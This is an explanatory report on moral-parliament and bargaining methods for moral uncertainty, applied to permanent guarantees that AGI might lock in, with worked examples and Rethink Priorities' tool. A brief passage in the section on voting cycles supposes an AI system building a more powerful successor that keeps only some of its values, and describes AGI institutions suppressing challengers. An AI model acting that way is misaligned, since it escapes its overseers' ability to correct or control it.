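# Running a moral-parliament simulation on permanent guarantees for a world after AGI

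## Moral uncertainty, parliaments and permanent guarantees

Should a society make a guarantee permanent when its members disagree about which moral theory is true? Governments have started to propose permanent guarantees about artificial intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked all nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Many people would accept that principle for the next decade. It is harder to decide whether it should still bind in a thousand years, when some AI systems may have interests that count morally, and moral theories differ on this.

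A moral parliament is a method for handling moral uncertainty by imagining an assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be correct, and the delegates bargain and vote. Philosophers devised it for individual choices, such as what to eat or how much to give away. This report applies it to permanent guarantees because of a claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might make a guarantee last for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

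### Moral uncertainty and credence

A person can know all the relevant facts about farms and animals and still be unsure whether eating meat is wrong. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) distinguishes this kind of doubt from doubt about a fact, such as whether it will rain. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example closer to the matter of permanent guarantees. The members of a government know exactly what a carbon tax would do: it would make people now alive somewhat poorer and people in the future better off by more. They are still unsure whether to pass it because they don't know how to weigh future people against present ones, and more climate research wouldn't help them decide.

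A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a moral theory being correct. Credences must add up to 1 across all the theories under consideration, so lowering one means raising at least one other. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on moral credences in AI alignment, adjusts credences to the situation and notes that lowering the credence in one theory may raise the credence in another that the situation gave no reason to favour.

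Philosophers are so divided over ethical theory that 95% confidence in a single theory looks hard to defend. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,741 respondents to a 2020 survey. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (ethics built on duties and rights), 31% towards consequentialism (only outcomes matter) and 37% towards virtue ethics (good character comes first). Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 34% gave some other answer. These percentages can't simply be adopted as credences, because they don't measure how good anyone's arguments are. MacAskill and colleagues add that people are overconfident in general. In the psychological studies they cite, subjects who called themselves 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Extending this finding to ethics is a reasonable inference, but it can't be tested in the same way because nobody can score moral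 beliefs against known answers.

Decision theory's standard response to uncertainty about facts is to choose the option with the highest expected value, and the same method might apply to moral uncertainty. In one example, a doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it almost completely. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns +100 to a full cure, +90 to a partial one and −100 to death, so B and C each have an expected value of 0, against 90 for A. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certainly not the best of the three. If moral uncertainty works the same way, the right choice for a morally uncertain person may be an option that none of the competing theories ranks first.

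Some philosophers deny that moral and factual uncertainty work the same way. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism, what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about facts, but not on their beliefs about moral principles. Elizabeth Harman argues that if their moral beliefs did matter, ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing, and that it doesn't. Externalism seems to me too strong a standard for a public decision, because people who disagree about which principles are true can't jointly follow advice to act on the true ones, and they still have to accept or reject the guarantee. An externalist can fairly reply that the decision will be right or wrong however they reach it. The parliament would then be a reasonable procedure with no special claim to find the right answer.

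### How AGI could make a guarantee last

In this report, a charter item is a single guarantee that someone proposes to adopt permanently after AGI. Adopting one would be an attempt at lock-in, a state in which a value or institution is very hard to change for a very long time. Constitutions are already meant to achieve something like this, but they do so for a few centuries at best. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would remove the main reasons constitutions fail.

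Their argument begins with how to preserve what a guarantee means. A written text records little of what its drafters meant, and later readers have to guess how it applies to cases that nobody foresaw. An AGI could instead learn from the founders how they understood a guarantee, one edge case at a time, and its operators could then store the entire system as digital data. The data need not decay if there are enough copies. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping, independently of the other copies. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and among five copies about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in many places protects against fires and earthquakes.

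Even a perfectly preserved guarantee is useless if nobody carries it out. Past rulers had to delegate to people with desires of their own, but an automated institution could delegate to AI systems built to pursue the guarantee. That requires solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend, and nobody has solved it yet. Even a well-aligned system might drift as it learned new things. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy of the original system for every high-stakes decision, and having many systems with slightly different histories vote so that random drift cancels out. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares the restarted copy to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

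The remaining threat is enemies, but an institution with uncontested economic and military power could watch for challengers and stop them early. Only alien civilisations or the eventual exhaustion of usable resources would then threaten it. The historical record fits this fairly well. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, and a world government would face no foreign armies. AGI might also make the deaths of leaders irrelevant, but the record is more mixed on how much that would matter. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing.

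They consider the parts about memory and enemies solid and the part about faithful execution less certain. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because a society willing to give up growth and new technology could stop changing. They claim only that lock-in is feasible. It would take agreement among a large majority of the world's economic and military powers, or a single power that dominated the rest, and they say little about how likely either is.

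The same machinery would preserve bad values just as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a leader with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy needs far fewer human supporters to keep the same values in force. Forethought also raises the possibility that committing to a few minimal moral norms could lead to a much wider lock-in. But a permanent guarantee can still allow some kinds of change. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Any vote on a charter item therefore has at least three possible results: adopt it outright, reject it, or adopt it with a way to amend it.

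### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. His short blog post *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) considers a person who is unsure whether total or average happiness is what matters, and who must decide whether to take an action that raises the total by 5 units and lowers the average by 2. Ordinary decision theory has no obvious way to weigh the gain against the loss, and the comparison is even harder when duties and virtues are involved.

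Bostrom proposed an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support and then vote, and the person who is unsure which theory is right acts on the result. Suppose someone has 10% credence in total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness, and 90% in egoism, the view that people should serve their own interests. The parliament mostly sides with the egoists, but the utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on small matters to win the one they care about most. The person might then give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and admitted that it left a lot open.

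Newberry and Ord turned the sketch into a definition in which an option is appropriate for a person if that person's moral parliament would endorse it. In the simplest version, the parliament has 100 delegates, and each moral theory gets one delegate for every percentage point of credence the person has in it. Newberry and Ord take the credences and the options as given. They treat the parliament as a family of methods because different voting rules produce different parliaments.

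They argue for it with a case of two theories and two options. Each theory rates a different option very highly and the other as barely tolerable. Intuitively, a compromise that is acceptable under both theories would be better than either option. The table below restates the case as a vote on a charter item, with invented ratings from 0 to 10 and credences of 70% and 30% in the two theories.

| Option | Rating by theory 1 (70 delegates) | Rating by theory 2 (30 delegates) | Votes before a deal | Votes after a deal |
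|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adopt permanently | 10 | 1 | 70 | 40 |
| B: reject | 1 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| C: adopt, with a way to amend | 6 | 6 | 0 | 60 |

In Bostrom's sketch, the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. Before any deal, the delegates of theory 1 expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, and those of theory 2 expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7. If 30 delegates from each side switch to C, the delegates of theory 1 expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, and those of theory 2 expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.0. Both sides therefore have reason to accept the deal, and C wins with 60 votes.

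Weighting the ratings by credence and adding them up gives 7.3 for A, 6 for C and 3.7 for B, so a person using this method would adopt the item permanently. The parliament can reach a compromise instead, but only because the delegates are mistaken about the rules. If the 70 delegates knew that the largest bloc wins outright, they would have no reason to concede anything.

### What a simulation adds and assumes

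Simulating a parliament requires specifying what the thought experiment leaves vague: which theories have seats, how many seats each has, how the votes work, and how each theory scores each item. A score is how much better (plus) or worse (minus) the world is with an item than without it, according to the theory. Anyone who disputes one of these inputs can change it and see whether the result changes. A result is more trustworthy if it holds under large changes in the credences than if it flips when five delegates change sides.

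The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built software for simulating a moral parliament, in which the seats can represent either the members of a real group or one person's credences. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the result is a compromise between people if the seats represent a group, and advice to a single uncertain person if they represent credences. Users can also enter their own worldviews, the organisation's term for a moral theory together with its values and attitude to risk.

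Five theories disagree about the long-term future sharply enough to make a useful parliament on charter items:

- Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, including that of everyone who will ever live, so that extra happy lives make the world better.
- Suffering-focused ethics gives the prevention of suffering priority over the creation of happiness.
- Rights-based ethics holds that individuals have claims that others may not violate, even to bring about a better outcome overall.
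- Person-affecting ethics holds that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, so that creating a new happy person is not in itself an improvement.
- Perfectionism values knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities for their own sake, apart from how much anyone enjoys them.

Virtue ethics, the most popular of the three families in the philosophers' survey, is not on this list. Perfectionism shares its interest in excellence but is a different theory. Whoever draws up such a list chooses which theories can bargain.

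The scores rest on bigger assumptions. One is that moral theories deal in quantities, which not all of them do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kant's ethics sorts actions into those that satisfy its basic principle and those that violate it, and doesn't specify whether murder is ten times as wrong as lying. A score of −3 for rights-based ethics on some item may therefore be more precise than the theory itself. Another assumption concerns scale. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* assumes that all the projects under comparison would do about the same amount of good in the view of someone who fully valued their effects, which keeps attention on the moral differences. That is reasonable for a handful of bioethics projects but much harder to accept for charter items, because one item might affect a few institutions and another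 might decide how many people ever live.

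## Theoretical arguments about how a moral parliament should decide

A parliament with agreed seats and scores still needs a rule for turning them into a decision, and the choice of rule can change the result. Newberry and Ord compare four rules using a small example about dinner. Rethink Priorities' software has its own versions of some of these rules.

### Kira's Dinner

Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence in Human Welfare, a form of utilitarianism that counts only human welfare. She has 30% in Vertebrate Welfare, which also counts pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, and 10% in Animal Welfare, which counts clams too. Her remaining 20% is in No Pork, a rule against ever eating pork.

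Newberry and Ord specify which meals each theory permits (the ticks below) but give no scores. The scores in the table are invented. They show how much better or worse each meal is than the curry.

| Meal | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that the meal is permissible | Credence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 2 ✓ | −10 | −10 | −10 | 40% | −5.2 |
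| Linguine with clams | 1 | 1 ✓ | −10 | 0 ✓ | 50% | −0.3 |
| Lentil curry | 0 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 0 ✓ | 30% | 0 |

Kira orders the pie if she follows the theory she finds most likely, the linguine if she picks the meal most likely to be permissible, and the curry if she goes by the weighted scores. Newberry and Ord think her moral parliament would plausibly choose the curry too, but that verdict is less certain than the others.

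### Following the likeliest theory or the likeliest option

Under My Favourite Theory, a person follows the moral theory in which they have the highest credence and may choose anything it permits. The rule is easy to use and doesn't require intertheoretic comparison, which is measuring different theories' stakes on the same scale. Kira doesn't have to work out how the death of a pig compares with breaking a rule about pork.

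If one always follows the theory one has the most credence in, the answer depends on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, but the 90% is spread evenly over ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism. Each version gets 9%, so this person would follow egoism and do something they are 90% sure is wrong.

The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two versions should count as one theory if the person is certain never to face a choice where they give different advice. This gets rid of pure duplicates, but most versions of a theory disagree somewhere. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss this reply and give a counterexample. Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she has 1% credence in each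 of 98 versions, and 2% in utilitarianism. All 98 versions favour the more equal of two distributions in front of her. But because they differ in a few rare cases, they still count as separate theories and Tracy has to follow utilitarianism, which seems reason enough to reject the rule.

An obvious fix is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which Newberry and Ord call My Favourite Option. Each option's score is the sum of the credences of all the theories that permit it. The linguine gets 30% from Vertebrate Welfare and 20% from No Pork, and the total of 50% is more than either other meal gets. Splitting a theory into versions no longer matters, because the credences of versions that agree about the case are added together.

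Neither rule accounts for stakes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a choice between A and B. On a theory with 51% credence, A is permissible and B is slightly wrong. On a theory with 49% credence, A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. Both rules select A, which looks reckless. In another of their cases, Susan is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Her first option is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems sensible, but neither rule can select it because no theory permits it.

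A defender can say that "higher stakes" is meaningless without a common scale for the theories, and that no such scale exists. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that one choice can be more important than a typical choice by a theory's own standards. Calling a choice "gravely wrong" may mean that it is important in this sense, which requires no common scale.

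### Adding up the scores

Maximising expected choiceworthiness is the rule of weighting each theory's scores by credence, adding them and taking the highest total. Choiceworthiness is the philosophers' word for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option. For an option A with scores s₁(A), s₂(A) and so on, the total is

p₁ × s₁(A) + p₂ × s₂(A) + …

The linguine's total is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.3, so it loses to the curry. It loses only because Animal Welfare scores it at −10 for the clams. If that score were −5, the total would be +0.2 and Kira should order the linguine.

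The main argument for the rule is that people already handle factual uncertainty this way. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience (a factual matter) or about which experiences make something a person (a moral one). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might need to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. It is also reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7, even though that digit could not have been otherwise. This is a reply to some people's objection that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise.

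Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think the analogy is weaker than it looks. A gambler can count every outcome in dollars, whereas moral theories may have no shared unit. They also find it more natural for a morally uncertain person to look for a good compromise than a good gamble. They don't think either point is enough to reject the rule.

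A more familiar worry is fanaticism, in which a theory with little credence dominates a decision because it claims enormous stakes. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Even very little credence in it would be enough to dictate how a person lives. MacAskill and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which someone has slight credence in an absolute ban on lying and could save lives by telling a lie. They suggest that absolutist theories may only rank options, without making a lie infinitely bad, in which case a voting method that uses rankings would limit their influence. Even if the absolutist theory does make a lie infinitely worse than letting people die, one could set the scale so that lying matters equally on that theory and its rival. Saving a life then has almost no weight on the absolutist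 theory, and the person should lie. They admit that this scale is less intuitive than the alternative and propose splitting one's credence between the two. The response works, but it makes the verdict depend on a choice of scale for which there is little evidence either way. It also helps less with the insect theory, whose stakes are finite and already comparable with those of other theories.

Finding a common scale is a problem even for theories that look very similar, such as utilitarianism and a version of prioritarianism that values a life by the square root of its length. If Betty is 16 and a drug would give her nine more years, the gain is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. If she is 64, the gain is still 9 for the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, for the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in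 the first case and about 16.5 in the second, and neither theory determines which rate is correct.

Some philosophers avoid this problem by choosing a fair rate instead of trying to find the true one. Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available option as equally good, and each theory's worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They argue that this gives each theory "equal say", so that its influence depends only on our credence in it.

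But equal say depends on which options are available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who hands out grants and is torn between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient species and one that counts only humans. The two columns of scores below are theirs. The totals were calculated for this report, using equal credences and dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

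| Application | All species | Humans only | Total without the rat research | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 | 2.34 | 1.23 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | −0.88 |

Nobody would fund the rat research, since disease eradication is better on both theories. Yet including it moves the grant from disease eradication to cash transfers, because the −50 widens the all-species scale so much that the differences between the other three projects become very small on it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose computing the variance only over options that no other option beats on every theory. Another remedy is to compute it over every decision a person could possibly face, which is tidier in principle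 but infeasible. Whoever draws up a list of charter items could cause the same problem by adding an item that every theory rejects.

*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) explains that giving every theory an equal say also conflicts with sensitivity to stakes. If every theory has exactly one vote, the votes can't reflect that a decision matters a great deal under one of them. Leicht proposes giving each theory the same number of points, which can be divided among the options in any proportion. A weakness of this method is that the result depends on where the zero on a theory's rating scale lies. If a theory rates two options 0 and 10, all its points go to the second option, but if it rates them 10 and 20, only two-thirds do, even though the gap between the options is the same.

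### Bargaining as if a lottery will decide

The parliament gives theories votes instead of adding up their scores, so it doesn't need a common scale. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a bloc of 51 delegates out of 100 then has a 49% chance of losing, so it has a reason to look for an option everyone can accept.

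The lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost nobody wanted, so Newberry and Ord keep the device from Bostrom's sketch, in which the delegates expect a lottery but the largest bloc wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice, but in a thought experiment we can stipulate that the delegates never find out.

The device makes compromises much easier to reach than adding up scores does. In the earlier example, option A scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, option B scores 1 and 10, and the compromise C scores 6 on both. Expected choiceworthiness favours C only if the credence in the first theory is between about 44% and 56%. In the parliament, C can win even when the first theory has 77 of the 100 delegates. If 28 of those 77 and all 23 of their opponents switch to C, it wins by 51 votes to 49, and both sides expect to do slightly better than without the deal.

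Newberry and Ord make a bolder claim, that a parliament could also settle on compromises that expected choiceworthiness would never select. Suppose both theories rate C at 5. No credences or exchange rate between the theories could make C the best option, because A or B would always have a higher weighted sum. But delegates who believe the lottery will decide the vote wouldn't choose C either, because with 50 delegates on each side, each expects 5.5 from the lottery and only 5 from the compromise. The claim holds only if delegates dislike risk or the parliament uses a different voting rule.

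Fanaticism is less of a threat in a parliament because a theory's number of delegates depends only on the credence assigned to it, not on how high the stakes are if it is true.

Newberry and Ord reason that Kira's parliament would settle on the curry, because 60 of the 100 delegates would oppose the pie, the Animal Welfare delegates would also oppose the linguine, and nobody would object strongly to the curry. The argument is attractive, but it's not clear who would make this deal. The curry is the worst meal for the Human Welfare delegates, so they would prefer any lottery that includes the pie. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates slightly prefer the linguine to the curry, and the Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer them for giving it up. The curry becomes likely if the delegates can also bargain over other issues, because the Human Welfare delegates care so little about this one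 dinner that they would trade their votes on it for small concessions elsewhere.

A participant in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* raises the same difficulty for a single choice between two options. One theory ranks A just above B, a slightly less probable theory ranks A far below B, and the parliament picks A. Other participants suggest that the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up, or that dummy bills be added so the delegates always have something to trade. They thereby concede that the parliament responds to stakes only when it has several questions to settle.

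### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and keep the bargaining. Their model uses Nash bargaining, a rule choosing the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains, here weighted by credence. Each theory's gain is its score for the outcome, u, minus its score for the disagreement point, d, which is what happens if the bargainers reach no deal. The rule selects the outcome with the largest value of

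(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

among outcomes that leave no theory worse off than at the disagreement point. Splitting a theory in two makes no difference, because the exponents of identical versions add up. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten makes no difference either. It multiplies the product by the same factor for every outcome, so the winner stays the same, and no common scale is needed.

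In one of their examples, two theories score three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash rule selects the middle option whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. Expected choiceworthiness does the same if one treats the two theories' scores as being on a common scale. The rules differ outside that range. At 80% credence, expected choiceworthiness selects the first theory's favourite, whereas the Nash rule selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of the favourite.

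Lotteries are essential to the rule because if an outcome gives even one theory no gain, the whole product is zero, however small that theory's credence. Without lotteries, a theory with 1% credence could veto the other side's favourite. In the example of Kira's dinner, if each theory's disagreement point is its worst meal, then on the invented scores every meal is the worst for some theory, and all three products are zero. When the theories bargain over dinner alone, the best lottery gives the linguine a chance of about 81% and the curry about 19%. Multiplying all of Animal Welfare's scores by a thousand, including its estimate of the harm to clams, wouldn't change these odds.

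The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obviously correct way to choose it. It could be each theory's worst available result, a lottery that gives each theory its favourite option with probability equal to its credence, or doing nothing. The choice can even reintroduce fanaticism. If a breakdown in talks would be terrible on a theory with 99% credence and only slightly bad on one with 1%, delegates of the dominant theory have a weak bargaining position and may have to accept their opponents' favourite option. For a charter, the natural disagreement point is a world without any permanent guarantees, and theories may differ a lot over how bad that would be.

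Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that the rule produces the right kind of compromise. Suppose James is unsure whether to give his money to a charity that fights poverty or one that helps animals. Many people in his position want to split the money, and the Nash rule can recommend doing so even when each extra pound does as much good as the last. But the rule then rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and sending everything to one charity just as highly. Few people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss instead. In the 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the later published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they found it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

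### Bargaining with property

Kaczmarek and colleagues think the intuition about splitting is worth preserving. They give each theory's representative a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other, and the disagreement point is what happens if each spends alone. Someone torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens will split the money in proportion to credence, because neither representative would gain from a contract.

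In a second case, the representatives do have something to gain. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create new people. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to each. The total utilitarian's score is 10f − 10c + 3m, and the anti-natalist's is −10f + 10c + 3m. If each representative spends half the money on their own favourite, the two projects cancel out and both score 0. The product of the scores simplifies to 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to malaria nets. Both representatives then score 3.

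In this version, credence determines who owns what, and the product has no exponents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put the credences in the exponents instead. A participant in the Polymath discussion gives a sensible reason for not doing both: if the disagreement point already reflects credence, the theories should have equal bargaining power, but if it is neutral, the more credible theory should have more.

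Many moral choices are harder to divide than money, so Kaczmarek and colleagues extend their account by giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning the decision equals the credence in their theory. The representatives can agree before the draw on what the winner will do. This lets the account handle Jackson cases, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a person should choose an option they know is not the best because every alternative is reckless. An example is the doctor who prescribes the drug that is certain to bring partial relief.

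Their moral version has 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. A canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's on Peter Singer's view and, in this example, a quarter as much on Shelly Kagan's. With equal credence in the two views and no contract, a coin toss decides which shaft to block, and the expected scores are 15 for Singer's side and 7.5 for Kagan's. Blocking neither gives 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to it even though each thinks another option is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues list 16 and 8, which doesn't match their own count of survivors, but the deal still benefits both sides. The discrepancy does change which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness, measured in giraffes. Blocking neither shaft scores higher than saving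 the canaries on the corrected figures, by 13.5 to 12.5, but lower on the printed ones, by 12 to 12.5.

Sometimes the representatives have no deal to make. Suppose a person has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. If the lottery tickets are taken literally, the person has a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to let the representatives bargain over the lottery and then take whichever option has the highest chance of winning, so the man is not pushed. This is very close to Newberry and Ord's device, which suggests that parliaments and markets are more alike than the metaphors imply.

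### Voting cycles and the size of the question

A parliament's votes can also contradict each other. Newberry and Ord give an example in which three theories each have a third of the delegates.

| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two to one, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. If the parliament votes on two options first and then pits the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote wins, so the person who sets the agenda decides the outcome. The same pattern could lead someone to pay a little to switch from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B back to A.

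Voting on one question at a time causes a second problem, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate with the example of Jenny. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give a fixed sum either to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. Her four possible combinations of choices score as follows under the two theories.

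| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

Under the Nash rule, if Jenny takes the two questions separately, she tosses a coin for each, and both theories have an expected score of 0. If she takes them together, she follows each theory on the question where it has more at stake, so she lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction. Both theories then score 9.

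If a moral parliament votes on narrow questions one at a time, it can make a sequence of decisions that every theory ranks below some other sequence. A single vote on everything a person will ever do would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord suspect that some inconsistency is almost unavoidable for any method that resists fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result for factual uncertainty, which shows that every approach either lets tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate, is too timid about such chances, or produces circular preferences.

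Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the dilemma against bargaining because any intermediate size seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree because they think a person's options are the plans that person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions at once, so she should, but she can't settle the rest of her life today. This answer is reasonable for Jenny but gives less guidance to a group of institutions, which can often choose how much to put on the agenda.

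A charter lies between the two extremes. If a parliament can accept or reject each of six items, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible packages, or combinations of accepted and rejected items. Scoring all 64 is feasible, and delegates can trade votes by supporting an item they mildly oppose in return for votes on an item they want more. But they can't trade a charter item for anything outside the charter, such as next year's budget. If the items are permanent, those who lose also can't reopen them later.

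Permanence also gives delegates a reason to shut each other out. A participant in the Polymath discussion reports that two workshops failed to solve a version of this problem. Suppose an AI system has values drawn from several moral theories and is deciding whether to build a more powerful successor that keeps the values of only some of those theories. The delegates of the theories it would keep have a reason to vote in favour, and together they may have a majority. The delegates could all promise in advance never to support such a proposal, but another participant doubts that they all would. Those who expect a chance to lock out their opponents first may prefer to keep it. The other remedy is to ban such motions, but the workshops found no definition of them without loopholes.

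## Published runs of the Rethink Priorities model

Kira's dinner involves three meals and four theories, few enough to work through by hand. Rethink Priorities' software applies many of the same decision rules to longer lists of options. The organisation's published runs all concern how to spend money or other resources, not permanent guarantees, but they show how much a result can depend on the choice of rule and on numbers that have little to do with ethics.

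### How the tool scores a project

Each worldview in the tool is a set of weights between 0 (no importance) and 1 (full importance). The original version covers five dimensions: who counts morally, whether future people count as much as present ones, whether creating good things matters as much as preventing bad ones, what makes an outcome valuable, and how much risk is acceptable. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. It gives weight to justice and equity but none to pleasure or pain, and is highly averse to risk.

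The options are "projects", and the original version has 19 hypothetical ones. Each has a scale, which is how much good it would do in the view of someone who fully valued all its effects. The user also enters the share of the benefit that goes to each category within a dimension, such as 90% to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. For each dimension, the software multiplies the shares by the worldview's weights and adds up the results. It then multiplies the dimensions together:

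score = scale × (result for dimension 1) × (result for dimension 2) × …

Risk works differently, because a worldview's attitude to risk changes how much weight it gives to the chances of failure, backfire and exceptional success.

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, gives all the weights and shares for a simpler version of the model without the risk dimension, so a worked example is possible. One of the projects gives hospitals antivirals for severe COVID-19. One of the worldviews, Rule of Rescue, puts people in the most immediate danger first.

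| Dimension | Shares × weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How badly off the beneficiaries are (bottom 1%, next 9%, next 40%, top 50%) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Present or future people | 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 | 1 |
| Incremental or systemic change | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Children, adults or the elderly | 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Saving or improving lives | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.91 |
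| Autonomy or general well-being | 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 | 1 |

The product is about 0.31, so under Rule of Rescue the antivirals get 31% of their scale. The shares in the first row sum to only 0.9, which looks like a slip. Assigning the missing 0.1 to the better-off half of the population would leave the score at about 0.31.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the dimensions as "additive contributors" to a project's score, but their results fit multiplication much better. Adding the six numbers would rank mask mandates second out of five projects under the Libertarian worldview, yet they report that this worldview strongly disfavours mask mandates. The difference matters because multiplication compounds small discounts. If a worldview gives a project 0.7 on each of the six dimensions, the project scores only about 0.12.

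Once every worldview has scored every project, the user picks one of eight allocation methods. My Favourite Theory, maximising expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining are versions of rules that philosophers discuss. The other five are:

- Maximin chooses the allocation that is best for the least satisfied worldview.
- Approval voting has delegates approve every allocation that scores above a threshold, and the one with the most approvals wins.
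- Borda voting awards projects points for their place in each worldview's ranking.
- Ranked-choice voting eliminates the least popular project in each round until one has a majority.
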